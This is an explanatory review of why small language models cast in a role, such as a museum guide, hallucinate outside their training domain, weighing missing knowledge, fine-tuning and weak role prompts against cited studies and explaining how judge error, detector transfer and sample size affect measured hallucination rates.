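Reminders during a conversation can slow a model's drift from its role. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with attention-deficit disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the character reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. A second model that monitored the conversation and wrote specific corrections reduced it by 87%. None of these methods eliminated drift, and giving reminders only after drift appeared worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule.

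The smallest of the four models had 35 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a guide on a tablet. A monitoring model would also need memory and time that a tablet may not have. The museum could use less of both by clearing the conversation whenever a new visitor picks up the tablet. That would stop one visitor's off-topic questions from affecting the answers the next visitor gets, but it wouldn't stop the role prompt's effect from weakening during a single long visit.

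## Evidence that separates the three explanations

All three explanations predict that the museum's guide will hallucinate more outside its training domain, so a higher hallucination rate there can't show which one is right. Their predictions differ when the museum changes only one thing at a time, such as adding the missing text to the prompt, replacing the fine-tuning examples, or strengthening the role prompt.

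| Explanation | Supply the missing text | Change the fine-tuning examples | Strengthen the role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide lacks the knowledge | Large fall in hallucinations | Fall only if the examples teach the facts, or teach it to abstain | Little change within the role |
| Fine-tuning taught it to invent | Some invention continues | Large fall | Little change within the role |
| The role prompt does not hold | Off-topic answers continue, though fewer are false | Fall only if the examples teach it to decline | Large fall outside the role, little change within it |

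These predictions overlap, because teaching the guide to say "I don't know" would lower its hallucination rate even if missing knowledge were the only cause. The predictions in the first column also depend on the model using a text it is given, which small models cannot always do. It therefore helps to start by testing directly whether models get facts wrong that they can normally state correctly.

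### Errors on facts the model can state

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. On TriviaQA, the models got about two-thirds of the questions right all six times and just under a third wrong all six times. On Natural Questions, they got about a third right every time and 60% to 64% wrong every time. Fewer than 6% of questions received a mix of right and wrong answers.

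The researchers then repeated the known questions with different prompts. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. With these prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

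Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, but they seem to be a small part of the total. On Natural Questions, Llama knew 30.8% of the answers and got 10.6% of those wrong with the ordinary prompts, which comes to 3.3% of all questions. It had failed all six times on another 64.4%. If it kept failing on those, about one error in 20 concerned a fact it knew. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives one in ten. These shares may be slightly high, because the new prompts included one worked example instead of three, which could have caused some of the errors.

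To check that the two groups of errors really differed, Simhi and colleagues altered the models' activations. They averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for hallucinated ones (H), then added the difference to the activations for a new answer (E):

E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the change. This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model has already stored the answer. With the ordinary prompts, it corrected 16% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts and 5% to 6% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference supports the sorting, although most errors in both groups remained.

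The model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts but failed to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the strongest models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models. A small guide has probably stored fewer facts, so the missing-knowledge view fits it better than it fits those models.

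Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were, for example by the probability they gave to the first token of an answer. The models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of their errors on known facts, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A guide that abstained only when its certainty was low would still make these errors.

Training for conversation appeared to make such errors more confident. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors on known facts had a probability of at least 0.5. In the conversational version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. This gives the fine-tuning view some support, but it doesn't show whether the errors became more common.

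### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, report a much higher figure. On average, 80.9% of the answers they analysed were hallucinations, with a range from 66.4% for Phi-4 to 87.6% for Mistral 7B. They tested ten open models, eight of which had at most 15 billion parameters, on 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won a tennis tournament or a Nobel Prize. Each model answered each question 150 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.

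This rate excludes some questions, so it is not a general hallucination rate for small models. The researchers wanted to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so they dropped any question to which a model gave fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones. That removed 22.3% of the questions on average, including ones that a model almost always got right and ones that it almost always got wrong. The rate over all questions would be about 63% if the models had answered every dropped question correctly, and about 85% if they had answered every one wrongly.

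The way the researchers collected and graded the answers also raised the figure. The prompt asked for an extensive answer with added details, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each answer as a whole. An answer with the right champion but a made-up score would therefore count as a hallucination. Answers that did not address the question also counted as hallucinations, while the few that amounted to "I don't know" (under 1%) did not count at all. Organizers had cancelled Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest in 2020, so any winner given for those events that year was false. The researchers describe all ten models as base models, which a museum would rarely have visitors use.

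Ricco and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate mainly because they fail to retrieve knowledge they have, since the models sometimes answered the same questions correctly. But five correct answers in 150 are weak evidence that a model knows something. When asked which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship, a model that picked one of the six countries at random would be right about 25 times in 150. Partial knowledge, where a model has narrowed the answer to a few candidates and guesses among them, explains many of the results just as well.

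Nobody had fine-tuned the models in this study for a role or limited their subjects. They still gave mostly wrong answers, so neither of the other two causes is necessary for a high error rate.

### Recognizing a limit and answering anyway

To test the third view, researchers need to know whether a model can tell that a question is outside its role. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models to play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions were about things invented after the character's time, and others were about people from a different story or period, such as Beth Harmon, the chess player in *The Queen's Gambit*.

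A model playing Shakespeare had to say whether it knew Beth Harmon, and the correct answer was "no". In a separate run, it had to say who taught her to play chess, choosing from four ordinary answers and "I cannot answer that question", which was correct. The table shows the results for the three open models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the limit | 94.1% | 87.8% | 62.6% |
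| Abstained | 37.5% | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Recognized the limit but answered | 52.0% | 37.4% | 24.7% |
| Did neither | 10.5% | 21.5% | 15.8% |

Llama had recognized the limit in the other run in 83% of the cases where it failed to abstain, compared with 63% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen. Qwen recognized the fewest limits of the three models but abstained the most, so recognizing a limit and acting on it seem to be largely separate abilities.

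The researchers next tested whether the models had stored the facts that their characters should not have known. They took the questions about people from other stories or periods for which a model had recognized that the answer was beyond its character's knowledge but still picked the true answer. They then asked the model for the same fact while it played the person the question was about, such as Beth Harmon. Llama answered correctly in 212 of 243 cases (87%), Gemma in 189 of 234 (81%) and Qwen in 51 of 101 (50%). Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. The models also did far better than chance with no role.

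These results favour the third explanation for why the models answered at all. Missing knowledge can't explain why a model playing Shakespeare correctly identifies Beth Harmon's teacher. Such answers are character hallucinations that are true but off-topic. Many of the other answers were false. The published rates imply that Llama recognized the limit but answered anyway on about 446 of the 732 questions about other people, and that about 203 of those answers were wrong. By the same calculation, about 40% of Gemma's answers in this group and 54% of Qwen's were false. The models gave these answers despite the role, and missing knowledge probably made many of them false.

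The role prompt in this test was also weak. It gave the character's name and a one-line profile and asked for the character's most likely answer, but it had no instruction to decline questions beyond the character's knowledge. The experiment shows that models often fail to act on a limit they have to infer, which may be harder than following a written rule.

A further test on GPT-4o, a much larger model, suggests that the prompt can matter a great deal. Han and colleagues asked whether the character knew the person, then asked the factual question in the same conversation. Abstention rose from 10.4% to 80.6% without new facts or retraining. They caution that GPT-4o's answers may simply have stayed consistent with its earlier "no", and they did not repeat the test on the open models.

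*CHARM* is less useful for judging the second explanation because all three open models had been trained for conversation. If that training rewarded answering over abstaining, it could have caused the same failures. Comparing each model with its base version would help tell the two explanations apart.

### Supplying the answer

If missing knowledge is the main problem, a passage that contains the answer should fix most of the errors. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested this on 4-bit copies of small models, including three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model first answered 1,000 questions from memory, and a question counted as known if the answer exactly matched the stored one. Pandey then repeated the questions with retrieved text. In the most favourable version, the first passage always contained the words of the answer. The collection held such a passage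 for 756 of the questions.

Without any text, the models by definition scored 0% on the unknown questions and 100% on the known ones. The table shows their scores with the favourable passages.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | Correct on unknown questions | Correct on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model learned one unknown answer in seven from the passages and lost about two in five of the answers it had known. Since it knew only 18.5% of the answers at the start, the net change in its accuracy was

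(0.815 × 14.6) − (0.185 × 41.6) = 4.2 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence against the missing-knowledge view than it first appears. Most errors persisted when the answer was in the prompt, but a passage counted as containing the answer if it merely had the right words. If the question were when Harrison finished H4, which was in 1759, a passage about a battle that year would qualify. Exact matching was also too strict, and counting partial and wordy answers as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. In addition, 24% of the largest Qwen model's failures were refusals, which are lost answers but not hallucinations.

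The selection also explains part of the loss of known answers. If a model guessed an answer correctly once, that answer would count as known, but the model might guess differently the next time. However, when the prompt changed, the models in *HACK* lost no more than 14% of the facts they had given correctly six times. A loss of 42% is much larger, so the added text probably did distract the model.

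Other evidence suggests small models can do much better with suitable text. In Thoresen and Smart's English test, where the passage actually answered the question, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B rarely hallucinated. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these models were newer and larger, and Thoresen and Smart counted unsupported words instead of exact matches. They also didn't ask the same questions without the passages, so their test doesn't show how many errors the text prevented.

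Ordinary search did worse in Pandey's experiment, leaving the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about three points less accurate than it was with no text. However, the collection covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the better of the two basic search methods put a passage with the answer in its top five results for 16.3% of questions. A museum that searches its own catalogue should find the right entry more often.

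The experiment did not test questions about rare subjects, which matter most to the missing-knowledge view. Pandey had prepared 500 of them, but the searches found no passage with the answer to any. A good passage may still help far more with a rare fact, such as who commanded the lifeboat, than with a common one.

### Changing what the model learns from

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) varied the fine-tuning examples but kept the model and its source the same. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television, with passages from the manual in the prompt. They trained one version on 416 questions and answers written by GPT-4o (distillation) and another on 416 written by Llama 3 8B itself (self-training). GPT-4o corrected both sets. They trained a third version on Llama's set plus 100 examples in which the passage didn't contain the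 answer and the right response was a form of "I don't know".

Three doctoral students in linguistics judged 100 answers from each version. Half the questions came from the test set for the manual, and half from online forums, where people often asked things the manual didn't cover. An answer counted as a hallucination if it included information not in the manual.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Hallucinations | Mistaken "I don't know" | Correct "I don't know" | Other good answers |
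|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13 | 0 | 24 | 51 |
| GPT-4o's examples | 9 | 2 | 22 | 56 |
| Its own examples | 7 | 0 | 26 | 56 |
| Its own examples and "I don't know" | 6 | 0 | 31 | 60 |

The last version gave 91 good answers, counting correct abstentions, compared with 75 before fine-tuning. It was the only version with a statistically significant improvement. It also lost no correct answers to mistaken abstention, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a loss of a few per cent. The fall in hallucinations from 13 to 6 is less certain, because with samples this small the margin of error on the difference is about eight points either way.

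Two other versions, fine-tuned on corrected answers to questions written by people, hallucinated in 13 and 14 answers. So fine-tuning on a small set of examples did not noticeably increase hallucination. These examples came with the relevant passages, which fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that the increase comes mainly from learning facts the model lacked.

The quality of the examples did seem to matter. The researchers also used an automatic check to find claims that the manual didn't support. These made up 9% of the claims from the original model, 5% from the version with "I don't know" examples, and 18% from a version trained on answers that a larger Llama model had tried to correct, mostly without success. The model and the manual were the same in each case, which supports the part of the second view that attributes hallucination to poor examples.

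The reason the "I don't know" examples helped is less clear. They may have undone a habit of answering without grounds, as the second view predicts, or they may equally have taught the model how to respond when it lacked a fact, in which case the missing fact was the original problem. Kang and colleagues had already shown that such examples can change how a model responds to unfamiliar questions without teaching it any more answers.

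Comparing self-training with distillation doesn't separate the three explanations either. Lewis and colleagues suspect that a model learns better from its own familiar wording, but the difference between seven hallucinations and nine is too small to show that one method was better. Both sets of examples also drew on the same sections of the manual.

### Limiting the use of stored knowledge

A character in a story should not use everything the model has stored. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, built a method called RoleFact to limit this. The model writes a reply in character, using a short profile and scenes retrieved from the script. It then splits the reply into separate claims and keeps every claim that the scenes support. For each of the others, it answers several times whether the story supports the claim. If k of m answers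 are "yes", the claim stays only when

k/m ≥ 0.6.

Finally, the model rewrites the reply without the claims that failed.

RoleFact's best-known results, an 18% improvement in factual precision and 44% fewer claims about events the character hasn't yet experienced, come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The study also tested two small models on trick questions, such as one that asks Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. RoleFact raised the share of supported claims from 41% to 49% for Vicuna 7B and from 50% to 62% for Llama 3 8B.

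The average number of supported claims in Llama's replies fell only slightly, from 5.0 to 4.8. When the researchers instead removed every claim that the retrieved scenes didn't support, the average fell to 4.1 and only 56% of the claims were supported. Excluding all stored knowledge therefore removed nearly a fifth of the supported claims and improved precision less.

The replies improved when the method limited knowledge from outside the role, but the timing results make it less clear that this supports the third explanation. In interviews about particular scenes, Llama made 29.6 claims per 100 replies that the character could not yet have known, and RoleFact reduced this to 17.1. But RoleFact checks whether the story supports a claim, not whether the character could know it yet. If Harry Potter mentions the Patronus charm in his first year at school, a correct check would accept the claim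 because he learns the charm later in the story. RoleFact presumably removed many early claims because the model had low confidence in them, so its effect here is closer to a repair for guessing.

Stored knowledge also supplied many of the correct claims. When Sadeq and colleagues disguised the names in GPT-3.5's prompts to make recall harder, the share of supported claims fell from 72% to 56%. That share was also lower for less popular characters, as the missing-knowledge view predicts. RoleFact seems to work by catching several kinds of doubtful claim, so we can't tell from its success which cause produced them.

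### When two causes produce one false answer

A model playing a museum guide gives a false answer to a question outside its role only if it fails to decline and then gets the answer wrong. Suppose visitors ask 100 specialist questions outside the role, and the guide declines 20 and gets half of the other 80 wrong, giving 40 false answers. If the museum supplied a good passage for every question and the guide then got only a tenth of its 80 answers wrong, it would give 8 false answers. It would also give 8 if the museum instead strengthened the role prompt until the guide declined 84 questions and still got half of the other 16 wrong.

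Either repair would remove four-fifths of the false answers, whichever failure came first. The museum could tell the two repairs apart only by also counting off-topic answers, which would stay at 80 with the passages and fall to 16 with the stronger prompt. The reminders in *OffTopicEval* clearly reduced off-topic answers, but the published results don't show how many false answers the reminders prevented.

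Causes can also combine within the role. A guide that lacks the lifeboat commander's name may invent one because its training examples never showed it how to abstain. Adding the name to the catalogue or adding training examples of "I don't know" would fix that answer, but only the added examples would help with other missing names.

None of these studies changed the text, the examples and the role prompt separately and together on the same small model. Doing so would take eight versions of the test, each with questions on rare subjects, unfamiliar tasks and subjects outside the role. For instance, if passages prevented hallucinations only after the model had trained on examples that used passages, the training would need to change in addition to supplying the missing facts.

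## How much of the rise comes from the way it is measured

All three explanations place the cause of the rise in the model. But the measured hallucination rate also depends on the questions and the judge, and both usually change when a researcher tests a model outside its training domain. The new questions may be harder for any model. The judge, whether a volunteer or a program, may also be less accurate on an unfamiliar subject. If the judge misses more false statements there, the measured rate will hide part of a real rise. If the judge marks more true statements as false, the measured rate can rise even when the model hallucinates no more than before.

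### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that the judge passes. If t is the true hallucination rate, the judge correctly flags t × sensitivity of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − t) × (1 − specificity) of them. The observed rate is the sum:

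observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

observed rate = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, but treats a correct answer as the positive result, so its "sensitivity" is specificity here. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the correction directly to a failure rate, as above. The formula works only if the judge flags false answers more often than sound ones.

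Judges vary a lot in how many hallucinations they catch and how many sound answers they pass. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses 800 answers selected from real conversations with language models. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of them, and six open models then checked the same answers. Mistral 7B caught 28% of the hallucinations and, by the published figures, passed 92% of the sound answers. Gemma 3 27B caught 72% and passed 72%. Mistral's verdicts would therefore give a hallucination rate of 14% for these answers, and Gemma's would give 42%.

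### A hidden rise and an invented one

Suppose the museum's guide hallucinates on 20% of questions in its training domain and 40% of questions outside it. Volunteers accept 95% of sound answers in both domains, but they catch fewer hallucinations outside the training domain.

| | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
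| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Answers correctly flagged | 18% | 24% |
| Answers wrongly flagged | 4% | 3% |
| Observed hallucination rate | 22% | 27% |

The true rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the observed rate rises only from 22% to 27%. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 is 0.20 and (0.27 − 0.05)/0.55 is 0.40. If the researcher had measured the volunteers' accuracy only in the familiar domain and used it for both, she would have estimated a rate of 0.22/0.85, or 26%, in the unfamiliar one and missed most of the rise. The volunteers' 60% detection rate in the unfamiliar domain is invented, but lay judges do tend to miss confident errors about unfamiliar subjects.

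Lower specificity has the opposite effect. Let the true rate be 20% in both domains and the sensitivity 90%, but let specificity fall from 95% to 80% outside the training domain. The observed rate there is

(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.34,

compared with 22% in the familiar domain, although the guide is no worse. This could easily happen with a program that rejects every claim it can't find in Wikipedia, or with one that a currency format sets off, as in the financial study.

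The correction also adds uncertainty, because the researcher has to estimate the judge's accuracy from answers that an expert has graded. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this. In the terms used here, if n is the number of answers judged, o the observed rate, and h and k the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the expert's sample, then

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/h + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/k] / (sens + spec − 1)².

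If each domain had 1,000 judged answers, and an expert had graded 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers for each domain, the corrected rates in the table would be 20% ± 5 percentage points and 40% ± 10 percentage points. The rise would still be clear, but the museum's curator would have had to grade 400 answers across the two domains.

### Why a judge's accuracy does not carry over

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's accuracy can be measured once and reused to correct the hallucination rate in new answers, even if hallucinations are more common there than in the expert's sample, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A simpler correction, based on the share of flags that are correct, fails even then because that share changes with the true hallucination rate. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 82% of flags are correct when the true rate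 is 20%, and 92% when it is 40%. An expert who regrades samples of flagged and passed answers therefore has to regrade new samples in each domain.

Sensitivity and specificity can also vary by subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured both on exam questions that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, had answered. The judge models received each question and the small model's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and classified whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used the exam's answer key to identify the wrong answers. These are the results for one judge, Gemma 4 31B, on Gemma 3 12B's answers.

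| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 89% | 48% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 88% |
| Law | 62% | 77% |
| Biology | 44% | 75% |

Some of the right answers that the judge rejected may have followed from poor reasoning, which would make those rejections reasonable. But comparing subjects by such verdicts could give the wrong direction of change in the error rate. With a second judge, Mistral Large, Gemma 3's apparent error rate rose from 22% in mathematics to 30% in biology, while its true error rate fell from 26% to 23%. Qwen's apparent error rates were about 18% in mathematics and 17% in biology, but its true rates were 27% and 28%.

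Fiedler's main concern is reusing a judge's accuracy on one model to correct another model's scores. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the accuracy of the judge, Mistral Large, on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model's score with the judge's accuracy on that model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Mistral Large had flagged 35% of Gemma's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, so the formula divided by about 0.09, which magnifies every error more than tenfold.

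PPI++ works better with weak judges. It starts from the error rate in the expert's sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on that sample. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is the expert's rate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

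Few studies of small models in roles report the judge's accuracy separately inside and outside the training domain. The human check of the role judge reported both, but it had about 25 pairs in each setting, too few to detect a moderate drop.

### Detectors outside the domain they were trained for

Trained detectors have the same weakness, often more severely. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a text classifier that scored an F1 of 0.915 on a general benchmark and 0.52 on biomedical claims. F1 depends partly on how common hallucinations are, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The general benchmark was also probably easier, because ChatGPT wrote its hallucinations on request.

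Most other recent tests use AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on the internal activity of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six domains, including law, finance and school science. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the test questions came from the domain the detector was trained on and 0.563 when they came from another. But the domains also differed in task (the financial questions, for example, asked whether a sentence was positive or negative), so part of the drop may come from the change of task rather than subject.

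A detector's score can fall as much between two sets of questions in the same field as it does between fields. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the set of medical questions it was trained on and 0.474 on another. "Medicine" may therefore be too broad a category for checking a detector, and so may "maritime history".

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found one reason detectors fail to transfer. They examined a test set that covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the data task and in about half on the other two. They wrote a rule that flagged every answer on the data task and no others. It scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 to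 0.75 for three published detectors. When tested on each task separately, one of these detectors, ReDeEP, scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

A detector like this may have learned which tasks tend to produce errors but have little ability to identify which answers are wrong. This is a serious problem when measuring a rise in hallucination, because if the unfamiliar questions resemble a task with many errors in the detector's training data, it will flag more of the answers whether or not they are false.

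When hallucinations are rare, false alarms can also inflate the measured rate. *HalluScan* (2026) tested detectors on three sets of questions, where the models hallucinated at rates of 2.5%, 74% and 93%. At a true rate of 2.5%, even a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report about 7%, and two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

There is some evidence that detectors can be made to travel better. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, had a model continue the conversation after its first answer, for up to 20 turns, while a trained detector scored each reply. They then looked for the sharpest spike in the scores,

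spike = largest value of |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|,

where S(k) is the score at turn k. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average spike was more than twice as large when the first answer was a hallucination, even on subjects the detector had not been trained on. Deng and colleagues report that the method beat its rivals across domains on four small models. But beating weak rivals doesn't show that its sensitivity and specificity stay constant from one domain to another, which is what a comparison of rates requires.

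Apart from the classifier that Chundru and Biswas trained, these detectors mostly rely on a model's internal activity, so the results may not apply to a detector such as HHEM, which compares an answer with a source text. General-purpose checks can still miss the errors typical of one field, as Li and Liu point out about finance, where an invented figure may look plausible.

### Some subjects are harder for every model

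Even a perfect judge would find different hallucination rates on different subjects. Ren and colleagues sorted their real conversations into 24 topics based on each conversation's first question. These are the rates for some of the topics.

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, times and calendars | 60% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
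| Casual conversation and greetings | 14% |
| Humour and jokes | 0% |

The conversations date from 2023 and involve 25 models, most of them small and open. One of them, Vicuna 13B, took part in 46% of the conversations. Ren and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models for a topic or compare topics inside and outside a role, so the variation shows how much rates can differ between subjects without a deliberate change of training domain. A museum that compared its guide's hallucination rate in small talk with its rate in arithmetic would find a large rise, however the guide had been trained.

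Part of the variation comes from what people ask for. A greeting makes few claims that could be false, while one error in a calculation makes the whole answer wrong. Ren and colleagues also counted 85 answers as hallucinations for conflicting with the user's request, and some of these would count as off-topic here. Their three annotators had studied computing-related subjects, so they may have caught mistakes in arithmetic more reliably than mistakes about medicine. Agreement between them was moderate (a kappa of 0.59), but the paper doesn't report it by topic.

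The rates for individual topics are also uncertain. The 800 answers cover 24 topics, an average of about 33 each, and the paper doesn't report the number for each topic. If the casual conversations included 28 answers, the 14% would represent four hallucinations, and the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 32%. For mathematics, 18 hallucinations in 30 answers would give an interval from 42% to 75%. The difference between these two topics is therefore probably real, but the order of medicine and finance is very weak evidence that their true rates differ. The 0% rate for joking doesn't show that models never hallucinate when joking, since a topic with no hallucinations in 20 answers could have a true rate as high as 16%.

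### Two models and two domains

A researcher needs a second model, trained on the other domain, to separate the effect of training from the effect of harder questions. Suppose the maritime museum and a railway museum fine-tune two copies of the same small model, A on questions about ships and B on the same number of questions about railways, and test both copies on both subjects.

| | Errors on ships | Errors on railways |
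|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on ships | 10% | 35% |
| Model B, trained on railways | 25% | 20% |

Model A's error rate rises by 25 points when it moves from ships to railways. But even model B, which trained on railways, gets 20% of the railway questions wrong, ten points more than A gets wrong on ships. Those ten points reflect harder questions. The other 15, from 20% to 35%, come from A being outside its training domain:

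(35 − 10) = (20 − 10) + (35 − 20).

This split comes from *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023), which examined more than 14,000 moves between domains across seven language tasks and 21 models. It found that a large drop in performance often reflected a harder domain. In some cases, a model did worse than on its home domain but still better than a model trained on the new one. A researcher who tested only the first model would have blamed its training for the drop, even though training on the new domain wouldn't have prevented it. The split can be calculated the same way for hallucination rates, although the models in the study are now old and it measured general task scores.

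The calculation assumes that the two effects add, so that being outside the training domain raises the error rate by the same number of points on easy and hard questions. It also assumes that the two models are equally good overall. The fourth number in the table is a partial check. Model B's error rate on ships is 15 points higher than A's, which matches the 15 points that A loses on railways.

If B had instead made errors on 35% of the ship questions, the two penalties would be 25 and 15 points. This could mean that B is five points worse than A overall, in which case the true penalty would be 20 points and only five points of A's rise would come from harder questions. Alternatively, leaving the training domain might raise the error rate more in one direction than in the other. Four error rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but training several copies of each model on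 different samples of examples would help by showing how much the copies differ by chance.

The design also reduces some of the problems caused by judge error. A and B answer the same railway questions, and the same judge grades both. If the judge is equally accurate on both models, its mistakes can shrink the difference between them but can't create one. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure the 15-point gap as about eight points. Fiedler's biology results suggest that a judge may not be equally accurate on both models, though two copies of one model should be more alike than Gemma and Qwen.

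Two museums can each fine-tune a guide, but they can't repeat pretraining, so the design can't show how much of a rise in hallucination comes from subjects that are rare in the pretraining text. The design also doesn't work well if each role prompt includes an instruction to decline the other museum's questions. The researcher would have to remove that instruction during the test, or she would measure abstention as well as errors.

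### How many answers a comparison needs

Small samples can produce or hide a rise by chance. A common standard is to collect enough answers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

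Telling hallucination rates of 20% and 30% apart takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 answers inside the training domain and 290 outside it. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 in each.

These figures assume a perfect judge. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, true hallucination rates of 20% and 30% would appear as 22% and 30.5%, and the sample size needed in each domain would rise to about 420. If sensitivity were 60% in both domains and specificity stayed at 95%, the observed rates would be 16% and 21.5%, and the sample size needed would be about 790.

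The formula also requires independent answers, and answers to the same question aren't independent. If the researcher collects m answers to each question and r is the correlation between them, she needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers as the formula gives. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, that means 870 answers to 174 questions. The correlation may well be higher, since the models in *HACK* rarely gave a mix of right and wrong answers to a question. At 0.9, she would need about 270 questions, almost as many as the 290 she would need if she asked each one once. She would usually do better to write new questions than to repeat old ones.

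A researcher who has already collected grouped answers can allow for this by resampling whole groups. She draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole scientific papers this way and also corrected for its judge model's errors. Grouping doesn't always matter much. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning with nearly four samples per question, resampling by question left the intervals almost unchanged. But those samples came from different models, which are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than one model is to repeat its own.

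Answers graded by the same person are not independent either. Suppose ten volunteers each grade 29 answers about ships, and ten others each grade 29 about railways. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same volunteer would raise the number of answers needed from 290 to about 700 per subject. Giving every volunteer equal numbers of answers from both subjects mostly cancels out the difference between strict and lenient volunteers, but it doesn't help with railway errors that all of them miss.
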